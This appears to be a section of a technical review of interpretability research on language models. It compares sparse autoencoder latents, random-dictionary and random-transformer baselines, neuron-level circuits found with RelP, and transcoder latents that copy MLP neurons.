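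RAVEL also makes it easier for a random dictionary to score well, because it uses labelled examples to learn which latents to swap between "Paris" and "Tokyo". With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, a large set of imprecise ones may together produce the right change. A good score then shows that the dictionary contains a usable combination, but is weaker evidence that any single latent represents a country.

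### How random the frozen SAEs are

The soft-frozen SAE gives the most striking results, so it matters how far a cosine limit of 0.8 lets its decoder directions move. The researchers chose this limit because the directions in ordinary SAEs don't seem to move far early in training. In a JumpReLU SAE, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5 per cent of the training steps, when most decoder directions were still close to their random starts, and was 0.86 at the end. The researchers suggest that SAEs may be "lazy", reducing the error through many small adjustments rather than by finding new directions.

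They also calculate that the probability of a given feature lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any of the 73,728 starting directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that the soft-frozen SAE can't be aligning its latents with features and must be using nearly random directions efficiently.

The calculation rules out an exact match with the feature but not a partial one. Let r be a latent's starting direction and f a feature at right angles to it. The latent is allowed to move to

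d = 0.8r + 0.6f,

which has a cosine of 0.8 with its start and 0.6 with the feature. If f happens to have one of the closer starts, the cosine can reach about 0.67. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A latent with a cosine of 0.6 to a feature is therefore a noisy version of that feature, and calling it random is misleading.

At a tighter limit of 0.95, a latent can reach a cosine of only about 0.31 with a feature at right angles to its start. Explained variance then falls from 0.785 to 0.691, probing with one latent from 0.659 to 0.637, and causal editing from 0.728 to 0.681. The researchers stress how little the probing and editing scores change. That does count against the tests, although a cosine of 0.31 is still about 15 times what chance would give.

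Results in Noël's *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) suggest that soft-frozen SAEs are similar to ordinary ones. Noël trained six TopK SAEs from the same random start on Gemma-2-2B. Two were soft-frozen, at 0.8 and 0.9, and the others varied in ordinary ways such as learning rate. He then switched off one latent at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed. When he measured every SAE at the same token, differences between the SAEs in particular latents' effects accounted for essentially none of the variance. Among the 93 latents that fired at a common position in all six SAEs, the only ones this result covers, soft-freezing made no detectable difference to which latents mattered.

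Noël's main finding is that comparing trained and random dictionaries by switching latents off can mislead. Researchers usually measure a latent's effect at the token where it fires most strongly, and that token depends on the SAE. Only 13.9 per cent of latents had the same strongest token in any two of the six SAEs. When Noël measured each SAE at its own strongest tokens, the disagreement between the SAEs rose to 7.6 per cent of the variance, and it came from the choice of token.

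Fixing the decoder leaves a different gap, because the encoder is still trained on 500 million tokens. Automated interpretability and sparse probing depend only on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, so training can still improve what these two tests measure. The decoder's directions are random, but the version behind the headline result draws them to match the covariance of real activations, which already gives them some information about the network. With directions drawn uniformly, explained variance drops from 0.57 to 0.43.

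Interpretability scores do fall when we remove the learning they depend on. The fixed encoder is the better control, and it does worse. Only about 30 per cent of its latents scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. The untrained SAE that Paulo and colleagues tested is an even cleaner control, and its latents scored barely above chance.

An SAE can get most of its interpretability and probing scores from an encoder that picks a few latents out of a very large set, even without good decoder directions. Its lead over neurons on those tests may therefore owe more to width and sparse selection than to the dictionary. The study didn't include MLP neurons, so it doesn't show how much of the lead comes from each.

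### SAEs trained on random transformers

A random transformer removes the language model's learning and leaves the SAE's intact. Bricken and colleagues had tried this on one layer by shuffling the weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did it for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

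| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random | Random |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Trained | Random |
| Noise control | Fresh noise at every token | Trained |

An embedding is the vector a token contributes to the residual stream at the start. The re-randomised versions draw each weight from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix, so the weights keep their typical size. In the noise control, a token gets a different vector each time it occurs, so the network's input carries no information about the text.

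The researchers scored 100 latents from each SAE on fuzzing, using the probability that the scoring model ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one. Guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. Detection scores behaved similarly. The random versions' explained variance and cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions were also closer to the trained model's than to the noise control's. In the smallest model, the random versions scored relatively low, and their gap with the trained version narrowed as models grew. Loss recovered can't be used for this comparison because a random transformer predicts so badly that no reconstruction could make it much worse.

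One measure did separate the models. For each latent, Heap and colleagues took the examples that activate it most and computed p_t, the share of its total activation that falls on token t. The entropy,

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t,

is 0 if the latent responds to a single token and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight. In the trained model, entropy rose through the layers. In the random versions it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way.

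Latents that fire on a single word score so well that an average score hides a difference between random and trained networks. In the random versions, separate latents fire on "small", "papers" and "tasks". Another fires on "lat" in "latimes", "Dovlatov" and "superlativeness", and a latent for "Stark" responds to Starkville, a lighting company and Tony Stark. In the trained model, a latent at layer 8 responds to "Development" and "Authority" in phrases about economic development. The random networks' latents became harder to describe as their entropy rose, whereas the trained network also had latents that responded to many tokens and were still easy to describe.

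Entropy is only a proxy for abstractness, since the noise control had the highest entropy and its latents were meaningless. A latent suggests more than word detection only if it has both high entropy and an accurate description.

### Structure that was already in the text

Why should a network with random weights yield readable latents? Heap and colleagues consider two possibilities. The input may already be a sparse sum of features, which random weights pass on. Suppose that x = Dz + ε, where z lists a few active features, the columns of D are their directions, and ε is a little noise. A random matrix W turns this into

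Wx = (WD)z + Wε.

The features and their strengths stay the same, and only the directions change, from D to WD. An SAE can learn the new directions as easily as the old ones. Words are sparse features of text, since each position contains just one of tens of thousands of tokens. The input to a random network therefore already has plenty of structure for the network to pass on.

The other possibility is that random networks create sparse structure. The researchers fed Gaussian noise through a random two-layer MLP and trained SAEs on the outputs. These were nearly as easy to reconstruct sparsely as the outputs the MLP produced from inputs built from 512 known features. Passing word vectors through such an MLP also made them easier to reconstruct at a given sparsity. The researchers leave open which effect matters more in a transformer.

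The width of the SAE may contribute too. The SAEs had 64 latents per dimension, or 32,768 latents for the smallest Pythia model and 262,144 for the 6.9-billion-parameter one. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so only the larger SAEs had room for a latent per token, and the random versions scored better in the larger models. But width can't be the whole explanation, because a much narrower SAE on the one-billion-parameter model, with about 4,000 latents, got similar interpretability scores.

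Heap and colleagues claim only that if SAEs find something in trained transformers that isn't in random ones, the average score wouldn't reveal it.

### Tests that random baselines fail

A high score on a test is worth more if the test separates trained from random systems. Noël argues that the usual measures can't do this, with a partial exception for tests that have an external ground truth. Chess provides such a ground truth, and Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. They think the difference may be harder to see in language, because a concept in text often comes with its own rare word, while nothing on a chessboard marks a knight fork so directly.

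*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) reports another exception, this time for the fixed decoder. It uses a task in which GPT-2 Small has to name the recipient of an action. Researchers had already worked out much of the mechanism the model uses for this task. Trained dictionaries did markedly better than those with random directions at controlling the model's answer when only a few latents could be changed. This limit makes it harder to pass the test by combining many imprecise latents.

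*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) replaces the whole encoder with a random one. The task is to match corresponding items, such as mathematical statements or medical terms, by the latents they activate, with more weight on rare latents. The researchers decided in advance that they would credit sparsity and the weighting instead of the SAE if a random dictionary with the same 131,072 latents and the same sparsity came within noise of the trained SAE on at least half of 16 tasks. The trained SAE was significantly ahead in 16 of 17 comparisons. Its lead in formal mathematics was between 0.10 and 0.55 in mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right match always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The random dictionary did worse than the plain activation vector on every task.

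The same control can also undermine a claim. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) uses which latents are active together to detect whether a model has undergone supervised fine-tuning. The detection was 15.9 standard deviations from the noise with a trained SAE and 16.4 with random directions of equal width and sparsity. The researchers therefore dropped the claim that they had found a signature in the SAE's latents, and noted that their detector doesn't need an SAE.

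As a random baseline for descriptions, *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of clinical-trial prediction, scores each unit on passages written for a different unit's name. The accuracy should be close to zero, and for SAE latents it was 2 to 4 per cent. For random directions and for the activation's own coordinates it was 36 to 66 per cent, because these are active on almost any text.

Frozen directions also can't pass a test of whether latents reappear when an SAE is retrained from a new random start. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on the same GPT-2 activations. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if its decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with any decoder direction there. The average latent reappeared about 75 per cent of the time. A random direction in 768 dimensions has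 a cosine of only about 0.14 with the closest of 16,384 others. Soft-frozen latents would fail too, because two that started in unrelated directions and moved as far as they could towards the same feature would have a cosine of about 0.36 with each other.

So ordinary SAEs do learn directions, and mostly the same ones in each training run. Most of the latents that almost never reappeared were of the kind that random transformers produce. Their descriptions mentioned substrings 39 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the stable latents, and removing these unstable latents had little effect on the reconstruction or the model's predictions. The reappearance of the stable directions still doesn't establish whether they come from the network or from the text.

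A method that uses raw coordinates can pass a random-network test without an SAE. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for readable features in small groups of a model's own dimensions. In untrained versions of two 4-billion-parameter models, none of 175 candidate features reached the study's threshold, and an unsupervised search found none in 200 attempts. In an untrained Mistral 7B, 11 candidates reached the threshold, and the unsupervised search found one feature, an incoherent mixture of words. A method that works on unlearned axes can therefore give good evidence about what a network has learned, if its measure is demanding enough.

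### Controlling false discoveries among latents

Wide dictionaries create a statistical problem of their own. Anyone who searches 30,000 latents for one that tracks sentiment will find some that appear to do so by luck. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, borrows a remedy from genetics and other fields with many variables. It gives each latent an artificial rival, called a knockoff, that has the same correlations with the other latents but contains no extra information about the label. The procedure has four steps:

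1. Generate one knockoff for each latent.
2. Train a classifier with an L1 penalty on all latents and knockoffs together.
3. For each latent, compute W, the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight.
4. Select the latents with W ≥ t, using the smallest t for which

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

A useless latent is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it. The number of latents that score at least t below their knockoffs therefore estimates how many useless latents score at least t above theirs. The estimated share of false discoveries can be at most q.

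Enkhbayar applied this to an SAE with 32,768 latents on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. He kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation and set q to 0.1. The procedure selected 129 latents at a threshold of 0.158, which implies that at most 11 latents scored at least 0.158 below their knockoffs.

The results support his conclusion that about a quarter of the latents carry information about sentiment, but not his conclusion that the other three-quarters carry none. The procedure limits false discoveries but not missed ones, so a latent it doesn't select may have too weak a signal or share its signal with another latent. He also describes the latents with very negative W as actively misleading, but some useless latents will get such values by chance, and the method relies on this. Setting q = 0.1 limits the average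 share of false discoveries over many repetitions, and doesn't guarantee that at most 13 of these 129 are false.

Even that guarantee rests on the doubtful assumption that the latents follow a normal distribution, which Enkhbayar uses to generate the knockoffs. SAE latents are never negative and are usually exactly zero; one of the top ten selected here is active on 5 per cent of the inputs. The theory requires a knockoff to be interchangeable with its latent, but a normally distributed knockoff is easy to tell apart from a latent like this. How much this inflates the number of discoveries is unknown.

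Unlike the other baselines, knockoffs test whether a latent's activity is associated with the label in a way that the other latents don't account for. Enkhbayar notes that this doesn't show that the model uses the latent. He didn't run the procedure on neurons, a random dictionary or a random transformer. A latent or neuron that fires on the word "terrible" would probably pass in all three.

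## Tracing a grammar task through neurons and through learned latents

The comparisons so far have mostly scored units one at a time, by how accurately a language model can describe them or how well they classify texts. To explain a network's behaviour, we need a set of units that together produce it, preferably a small set. Earlier research found that such sets were far larger for neurons than for SAE latents. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this gap came from studying the wrong vector and ranking the neurons badly.

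They use "sparse" in their title to claim that only a few neurons matter for a given task, not that L0 is low. Nearly all the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, the model they study most, are nonzero on every token because its gated MLPs have a smooth nonlinearity.

### Circuits, faithfulness and completeness

The task is subject–verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". The benchmark has four types of sentence:

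| Type | Beginning of the sentence | Noun that determines the verb | Correct verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | parents | are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | managers | like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | athlete | does |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | secretaries | have |

Each input has a partner in which the number of the noun is different, such as "The parent" for "The parents". The measure of performance, m, is the model's logit for the correct verb minus its logit for the other form. (A logit is the score a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities.)

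A circuit is a part of the network's computation that accounts for a behaviour. It consists of nodes and the connections between them. Here a node is one neuron or latent at one token position, so the same neuron counts twice if it matters at two positions.

Researchers test a circuit by mean ablation, which sets every node outside the circuit to its average over a dataset and lets the rest of the network run as usual. If a neuron's activation is 2 after plural subjects and 0 after singular ones, and the dataset has equal numbers of both, ablation fixes it at 1. Later layers then receive the same value from that neuron whether the subject is singular or plural.

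Let m(M) be the average performance of the full model, m(C) the performance when only circuit C is intact, m(M∖C) the performance when only the circuit is ablated, and m(∅) the performance when every node is ablated. Then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Suppose the full model favours "are" after "The parents" by 4.0, and ablating every node reduces this to 0.5. If the circuit alone gives 3.65, its faithfulness is (3.65 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5) = 0.9. If ablating only the circuit leaves 0.85, its completeness is (0.85 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5) = 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because nothing outside it should be able to do the task.

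A faithful circuit may still explain only a small part of the model. The averages supply everything the sentences have in common, including that a verb comes next, so the circuit only has to add whether the subject is singular or plural. The measure also leaves out every word except the two verb forms. Because it averages scores over sentences, errors can cancel. If the full model scores 4 on each of two sentences and the fully ablated model scores 0, a circuit that scores 9 and −1 has a faithfulness of 1 but chooses the wrong verb in the second sentence.

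### The earlier lead for latents

The result that Arora's team set out to challenge comes from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They used SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer of two models. To treat the latents as part of the model, they wrote each activation vector as

x = x̂ + ε,

where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction and ε is its error. This changes nothing in the model's output, but each latent, and each error vector, can now be a node. They ranked the nodes by their estimated effect on the choice of verb and kept those above a threshold.

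| Model | Nodes for most of the performance, using SAEs | Nodes for half the performance, using "neurons" |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | about 100 | about 1,500 |
| Gemma-2-2B | about 500 | about 50,000 |

The SAE circuits also suggested how the models did the task. For agreement across a relative clause, some latents detected whether the main noun was singular or plural, others detected where the clause began and ended, and others promoted a particular verb form. To keep the number of latents manageable, Marks and colleagues interpreted smaller circuits than those in the table. The one for Pythia had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

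Their baseline was weaker than one limited to neurons in the usual sense, because they counted any coordinate of an activation vector as a neuron, whether or not a nonlinearity acts on it. The coordinates of the MLP output, the attention output and the residual stream are more or less arbitrary axes, so a circuit unsurprisingly needs many of them.

### From the MLP output to the hidden layer

Arora and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B, using SAEs with eight latents per dimension from the public Llama Scope collection. For each type of sentence, they used 300 pairs of inputs to choose the circuit's nodes and 40 other pairs to test the circuit. Each circuit used one kind of unit, such as MLP neurons or SAE latents for the MLP output.

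They first replaced the coordinates of the MLP output with the neurons of the hidden layer, which form a privileged basis. This made circuits about a hundred times smaller at similar faithfulness and completeness. Marks's team had found a gap of about the same size in Gemma-2-2B, although their circuits mixed units from different parts of the model.

The change can have such a large effect because each neuron writes to many coordinates of the MLP output. A neuron adds one column of W_out to the residual stream, and in Llama that column has 4,096 entries. Suppose a single neuron carries the information that the subject is plural, and each entry of its column contributes equally to the logit difference. Capturing even half of that neuron's effect would then take 2,048 coordinates of the MLP output. Real columns are less even, so fewer coordinates might be enough, but the information is still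 spread over many of them.

The estimated effects fit this explanation. They varied more among neurons than among MLP-output coordinates and included more extreme values, so a few neurons could account for more of the total effect. The most important neurons were also spread across the model's layers, whereas the most important MLP-output coordinates were concentrated in the last two.

### Estimating each neuron's effect

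Hidden-layer neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE latents. The second change was a better way of choosing them.

Activation patching measures a neuron's effect directly. Researchers run the model on "The parents", replace the neuron's activation with its value for "The parent", and measure how much m changes. But Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, which makes about 2.3 million nodes for a five-token input, and each would need its own run. Researchers therefore estimate the effects from gradients, which a backward pass computes for many nodes at once.

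The simplest estimate, attribution patching, multiplies the change in the neuron's activation by the slope of m at the original input. This goes wrong if the slope changes between the two values. Integrated gradients instead averages the slope over several points between them:

score = (v(x) − v(x′)) × (average slope of m between v(x′) and v(x)),

where v(x) is the neuron's activation on the original input and v(x′) is its activation on the partner. Suppose m depends on the neuron through ReLU(v − 1), and v falls from 3 to 0 when the subject becomes singular:

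| Method | Calculation | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | ReLU(3 − 1) − ReLU(0 − 1) | 2 |
| Attribution patching | 3 × 1 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients with 10 points | 3 × 7/10 | 2.1 |

The slope is 1 only when v is above 1, which is true of seven of the ten points 0.3, 0.6, …, 3.0. More points would bring the estimate closer to 2, but each requires another backward pass.

RelP, short for relevance patching, needs only one backward pass. It replaces the ordinary slope with a coefficient calculated by treating parts of the network as constants, fixed at their values on the current input. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, adapted it from an older method for explaining predictions; Arora's team developed the same approach at about the same time. For Llama, it has four rules:

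1. **Normalisation.** Before each block, the model divides the residual-stream vector by a measure of its size. Doubling the whole vector therefore changes almost nothing, and if we multiply each coordinate by its ordinary slope, the products add up to about zero. RelP treats the divisor as a constant, which prevents this.
2. **The MLP's nonlinearity.** SiLU, the function Llama uses, multiplies its input u by a number σ(u) between 0 and 1. At u = −1.28, its output is −0.28 but its slope is almost zero, so an ordinary gradient would give that input no importance. RelP treats σ(u) = 0.22 as a constant and uses it as the slope, and −1.28 × 0.22 gives the full output of −0.28.
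3. **Attention.** RelP treats the attention weights, which determine how much each token position draws from the others, as constants.
4. **The product in a gated MLP.** If a neuron's activation is 3 × 4 = 12 and both factors depend on the same input, multiplying each factor by its slope gives 12 + 12 = 24. RelP halves the result.

With these rules and a baseline of zero, the scores in each layer add up to the same total. RelP isn't more accurate than attribution patching for every function. Both would give 3 in the ReLU example. The case for RelP is mainly empirical. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested both methods on the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, using a task that requires naming the recipient of an action. RelP had a correlation of 0.956 with activation patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching.

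RelP's advantage also depends on what it ranks. On a benchmark that ranks whole attention heads and MLP blocks, it was no better than the simple gradient. Arora and colleagues describe RelP as the best method on this benchmark, but their scores, averaged over five tasks, give it an error of 0.084, compared with 0.080 for a version of attribution patching.

### Two hundred neurons

With RelP, neuron circuits needed about 200 nodes to reach near-perfect faithfulness and completeness on the grammar task, which made them about as small as circuits built from SAE latents for the MLP output. RelP helped the MLP-output SAEs only slightly and didn't help the residual-stream SAEs.

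The improvement can't be an artefact of RelP's approximations, because RelP only selects the neurons, and the final test ablates the rest in the original model. Even better selection methods may exist, so 200 is an upper limit on the number of neurons needed. The sizes of the SAE circuits are also upper limits.

RelP alone does not make neuron circuits as small as latent circuits. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied it to Pythia-70M, following Marks's procedure, they still needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half the performance, whereas about 100 latents explain most of it. They probably used the same broad definition of a neuron, which would explain why a better ranking made so little difference.

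Researchers don't have matched pairs of inputs for most behaviours, so Arora and colleagues also selected nodes using only the original sentences, with zero as the baseline instead of the activation on a partner. Hidden-layer neurons still gave much smaller circuits than the other sets of coordinates, and RelP still did better than integrated gradients, which shows that the selection doesn't need pairs. However, the sentences came from the same templates and the final test still compared the two verb forms, so the experiment doesn't show that the method works equally well on ordinary text.

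The main pattern also appeared in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In Gemma-2-2B, using hidden-layer neurons instead of MLP-output coordinates again made circuits about a hundred times smaller. The neurons came close to the SAEs in both models, and in Gemma-2-2B it made little difference whether the SAEs had 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

### From Dallas to Austin

We can learn little about how a model combines facts from a circuit for choosing between "is" and "are", so Arora and colleagues also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer this, the model must get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had previously traced the same reasoning in a Claude model using cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can contribute to the MLP outputs of several layers.

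For the Dallas question, RelP selected 257 neurons in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers had first excluded 12 neurons that appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many positions. They then picked 23 of the 257 whose descriptions seemed particularly meaningful and sorted them into the six categories the Anthropic researchers used: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

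To test these labels, they multiplied the activations in each group by a number between −4 and 4. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For example, suppressing the two "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of another state. Scaling the "state" group did not change the top answer.

They also steered a single "say a capital" neuron on all 50 questions in their dataset, multiplying its activation by values from 0 to 2. For most questions, they could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". A single neuron can therefore have a consistent and understandable effect, without any learned dictionary.

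This is good evidence that the selected neurons affect the answer, but weaker evidence that the model's computation divides naturally into these six steps. The researchers knew the categories in advance and chose less than a tenth of the circuit to fit them. They also chose a separate multiplier for each group. Steering random groups of equally influential neurons would be a useful control, because large changes to any influential neurons might disrupt the answer.

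### Few neurons, but hard ones to read

A small circuit can still consist of neurons that no one understands. One of the two "Dallas" neurons is described mainly in terms of Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un". In the circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", one neuron's automatic description mentions words for qualities or categories, but the researchers read the texts that activate it most strongly and found that it responds to plural nouns in several languages.

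Addition problems show the difficulty more clearly. Arora and colleagues ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, looked for neurons that mattered only when the answer ended in a particular digit, and found at least one for each digit. When a problem whose answer ends in 7 is paired with one whose answer doesn't, one of the neurons for 7 has a higher score on the first problem 99 per cent of the time. Yet its automatic description is about years such as 2017 and 1797 in texts about US presidents or history. The researchers found its role in addition only because they had labelled the problems by the last digit of the answer.

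The connections between neurons are even harder to read. Starting with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of 0.8. (The paper gives this as 10 per cent of the possible connections, but it also gives an upper limit of 500,000, which would make it 20 per cent.) They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and in a second paper from 2026 they automate grouping and describing the neurons. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) instead trains models with most of their weights set to zero so that their circuits are easier to understand.

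Latents did have a practical advantage when people had to decide which nodes to remove. In the first version of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. They inspected the 67 SAE features in its circuit and removed 55 that seemed irrelevant to the profession. Removing them raised accuracy on balanced data from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent. They abandoned the same procedure for neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used labels from the balanced data to choose 55 neurons to remove, accuracy rose only to 75.5 per cent. But these "neurons" were again mostly arbitrary coordinates, so the experiment needs repeating with hidden-layer neurons.

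### Error terms, attention and the residual stream

SAE circuits have an advantage over neuron circuits because they can include error nodes. An error node contains everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, which in Llama is a vector of 4,096 numbers, but it counts as one node. Marks and colleagues say that such nodes can't be fairly compared with neurons, and they also tested circuits without error nodes. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely limited performance, while removing those for the MLP and attention outputs did less damage. Arora and colleagues allowed error nodes in their SAE circuits, and the neurons still matched those circuits, which strengthens the result.

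The neurons also require no extra training. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* points out that Marks's method needs three SAEs per layer, which often have more parameters than the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, three SAEs per layer with 32,768 latents each would have about 26 billion encoder and decoder weights, roughly three times as many as the model.

SAEs remain useful for the residual stream and the attention output, where there are no neurons to use instead. The comparison for the MLP is incomplete because the grammar experiments included SAEs for the MLP output but not transcoders, which would be fairer to compare with neurons.

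Arora and colleagues also leave attention out of the test. They ablate the MLP neurons outside a circuit but keep the attention heads running, so the 200 neurons aren't enough to do the task by themselves. In "The secretaries near the cars", the important neurons at "secretaries" tend to respond to the noun's number, and those at "cars" to the form of the verb. Attention has to carry the information from one position to the other. RelP can trace how a neuron at "secretaries" influences one at "cars", but it can't explain why attention connects those two words, because it treats the attention weights as constants.

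## Learned latents that are close copies of neurons

The grammar experiments compared neurons with SAE latents but left out transcoders, whose latents serve the same function as neurons. If circuits of neurons can be about as small as circuits of latents, one possible reason is that many latents are copies of neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for such copies in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

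Researchers found that a great many of the transcoder's latents are close copies of neurons. They also argue that the remaining latents correspond to little in the MLP, but that claim depends on how the transcoder was trained.

### Two units from each neuron

All these models have gated MLPs, in which a neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the block's input h:

g = w_gate · h

u = w_up · h

a = σ(g) · u

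The nonlinearity σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative numbers to nearly zero. A strong activation therefore usually requires a positive g, and the activation then has the same sign as u. With SiLU and g = 3, the activation is 8.6 when u = 3 and −8.6 when u = −3. With g = −3, its magnitude is only about 0.4 for either value of u.

When g is large, a is close to the product gu, which we can rewrite as

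gu = ((g + u)/2)² − ((g − u)/2)².

Since g + u = (w_gate + w_up) · h, the neuron is strongly positive when the input points along w_gate + w_up, and it then adds its column of W_out to the residual stream. It is strongly negative when the input points along w_gate − w_up, and it then subtracts that column. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two units, each with one input direction and one output direction. The copying autoencoder described earlier also split neurons by sign, but both of its halves depended on the same coordinate, whereas the two halves here can respond to quite different inputs.

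They call a latent a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine above a threshold, 0.6 or 0.7, with the input and output directions, respectively, of the same neuron. Such matches don't arise by chance. In Gemma 3 4B, where the vectors have 2,560 dimensions and a layer has 10,240 neurons, a random direction has a cosine of only about 0.08 with the closest neuron. In most of the transcoders, the matching latents also form a separate cluster rather than the tail of a continuous distribution. "Copy" is still a loose word, because at a cosine of 0.7, about half of a latent's squared length lies in directions orthogonal to the neuron's.

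The copies fire on much the same text as their neurons. For 238 latents with closely matching decoders, the researchers measured how well the neuron's activation predicts whether the latent fires, and the median AUC was 0.977. AUC is the probability that the neuron is more active on a token where the latent fires than on one where it doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. The agreement depends heavily on how well the encoders match. The median was nearly 1 for encoder cosines above 0.85 but only about 0.66 for those between 0.5 and 0.7, which is a reason to prefer the stricter threshold. Copies are also more selective than their neurons. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical copy fires about a third as often as its neuron appears among the 32 strongest.

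### A small part of the dictionary, a large part of the activity

With a threshold of 0.7, six of the transcoders show the range of results:

| Transcoder | Copies in the dictionary, later half of the layers | Share of activations, first half | Share of activations, later half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 9.4% | 46% | 55% |
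| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32,768 latents | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.2% | 10% | 25% |

According to the paper's summary, copies account for over half of all activations in late layers. This holds for most of the transcoders at a threshold of 0.6, measured at a single layer two-thirds of the way through each model. It holds for seven of the 13 at the stricter threshold, averaged over the later half of the layers. Copies are usually less common in early layers, though not always rare there. In Gemma 3 4B, their share rises from near zero in the first layers to more than half by the middle.

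Copies make up a much larger share of active latents than of the dictionary because they fire far more often than other latents. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, about 23,000 of the 262,000 latents are copies by the looser criterion. On a typical token, 47 latents are active, and about 30 of them are copies. The average copy fires roughly 12 times as often as the average among other latents that ever fire. A late-layer latent chosen because it was active on an interesting token is therefore likely to be a copy of a neuron, or of half of one.

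Close copies of neurons are also common in circuits. Shabalin and Piotrowski built attribution graphs for nine of the transcoders, tracing how active latents lead to a prediction. In the last third of the layers, copies made up about 38 per cent of the nodes for one transcoder and at least 40 per cent for the other eight.

### How the latents respond to small changes

To find out whether the other latents also reflect the MLP's computation, the researchers compared Jacobians. The Jacobian of an MLP block at a given token is a matrix that lists how much each output number would change if each input number changed slightly. The transcoder has a Jacobian too, which is easy to write down. If latent i has encoder direction e_i and decoder direction d_i, it is the sum of the matrices

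d_i e_iᵀ

over the active latents. One can then treat the two matrices as long lists of numbers and compute their cosine.

At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The latents that closely copy neurons also reached about 0.3 on their own, while all the other latents together reached about 0.05. In the later layers of five other Gemma transcoders, the copies again matched the MLP's Jacobian as well as the whole dictionary did. An equal number of the most active neurons matched it better than either, with a cosine 0.1 to 0.2 higher.

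In a simple case, this test doesn't favour copies, even though the MLP's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron. Suppose four neurons are active, with perpendicular input directions, perpendicular output directions and equal slopes. A latent that copies one of them has a cosine of 0.5 with the MLP's Jacobian, and so does a latent that reads the average of the four input directions and writes the average of the four output directions. A latent that combines neurons can therefore score as high as a copy if it combines the same neurons in its input and output directions. The low score of the remaining latents suggests that most of them don't combine the same neurons in both.

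However, the Jacobian describes only small changes around one input. A latent could correctly predict the effect of a whole concept appearing or disappearing and still get the local slopes wrong. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test this with interventions on the transcoders in general.

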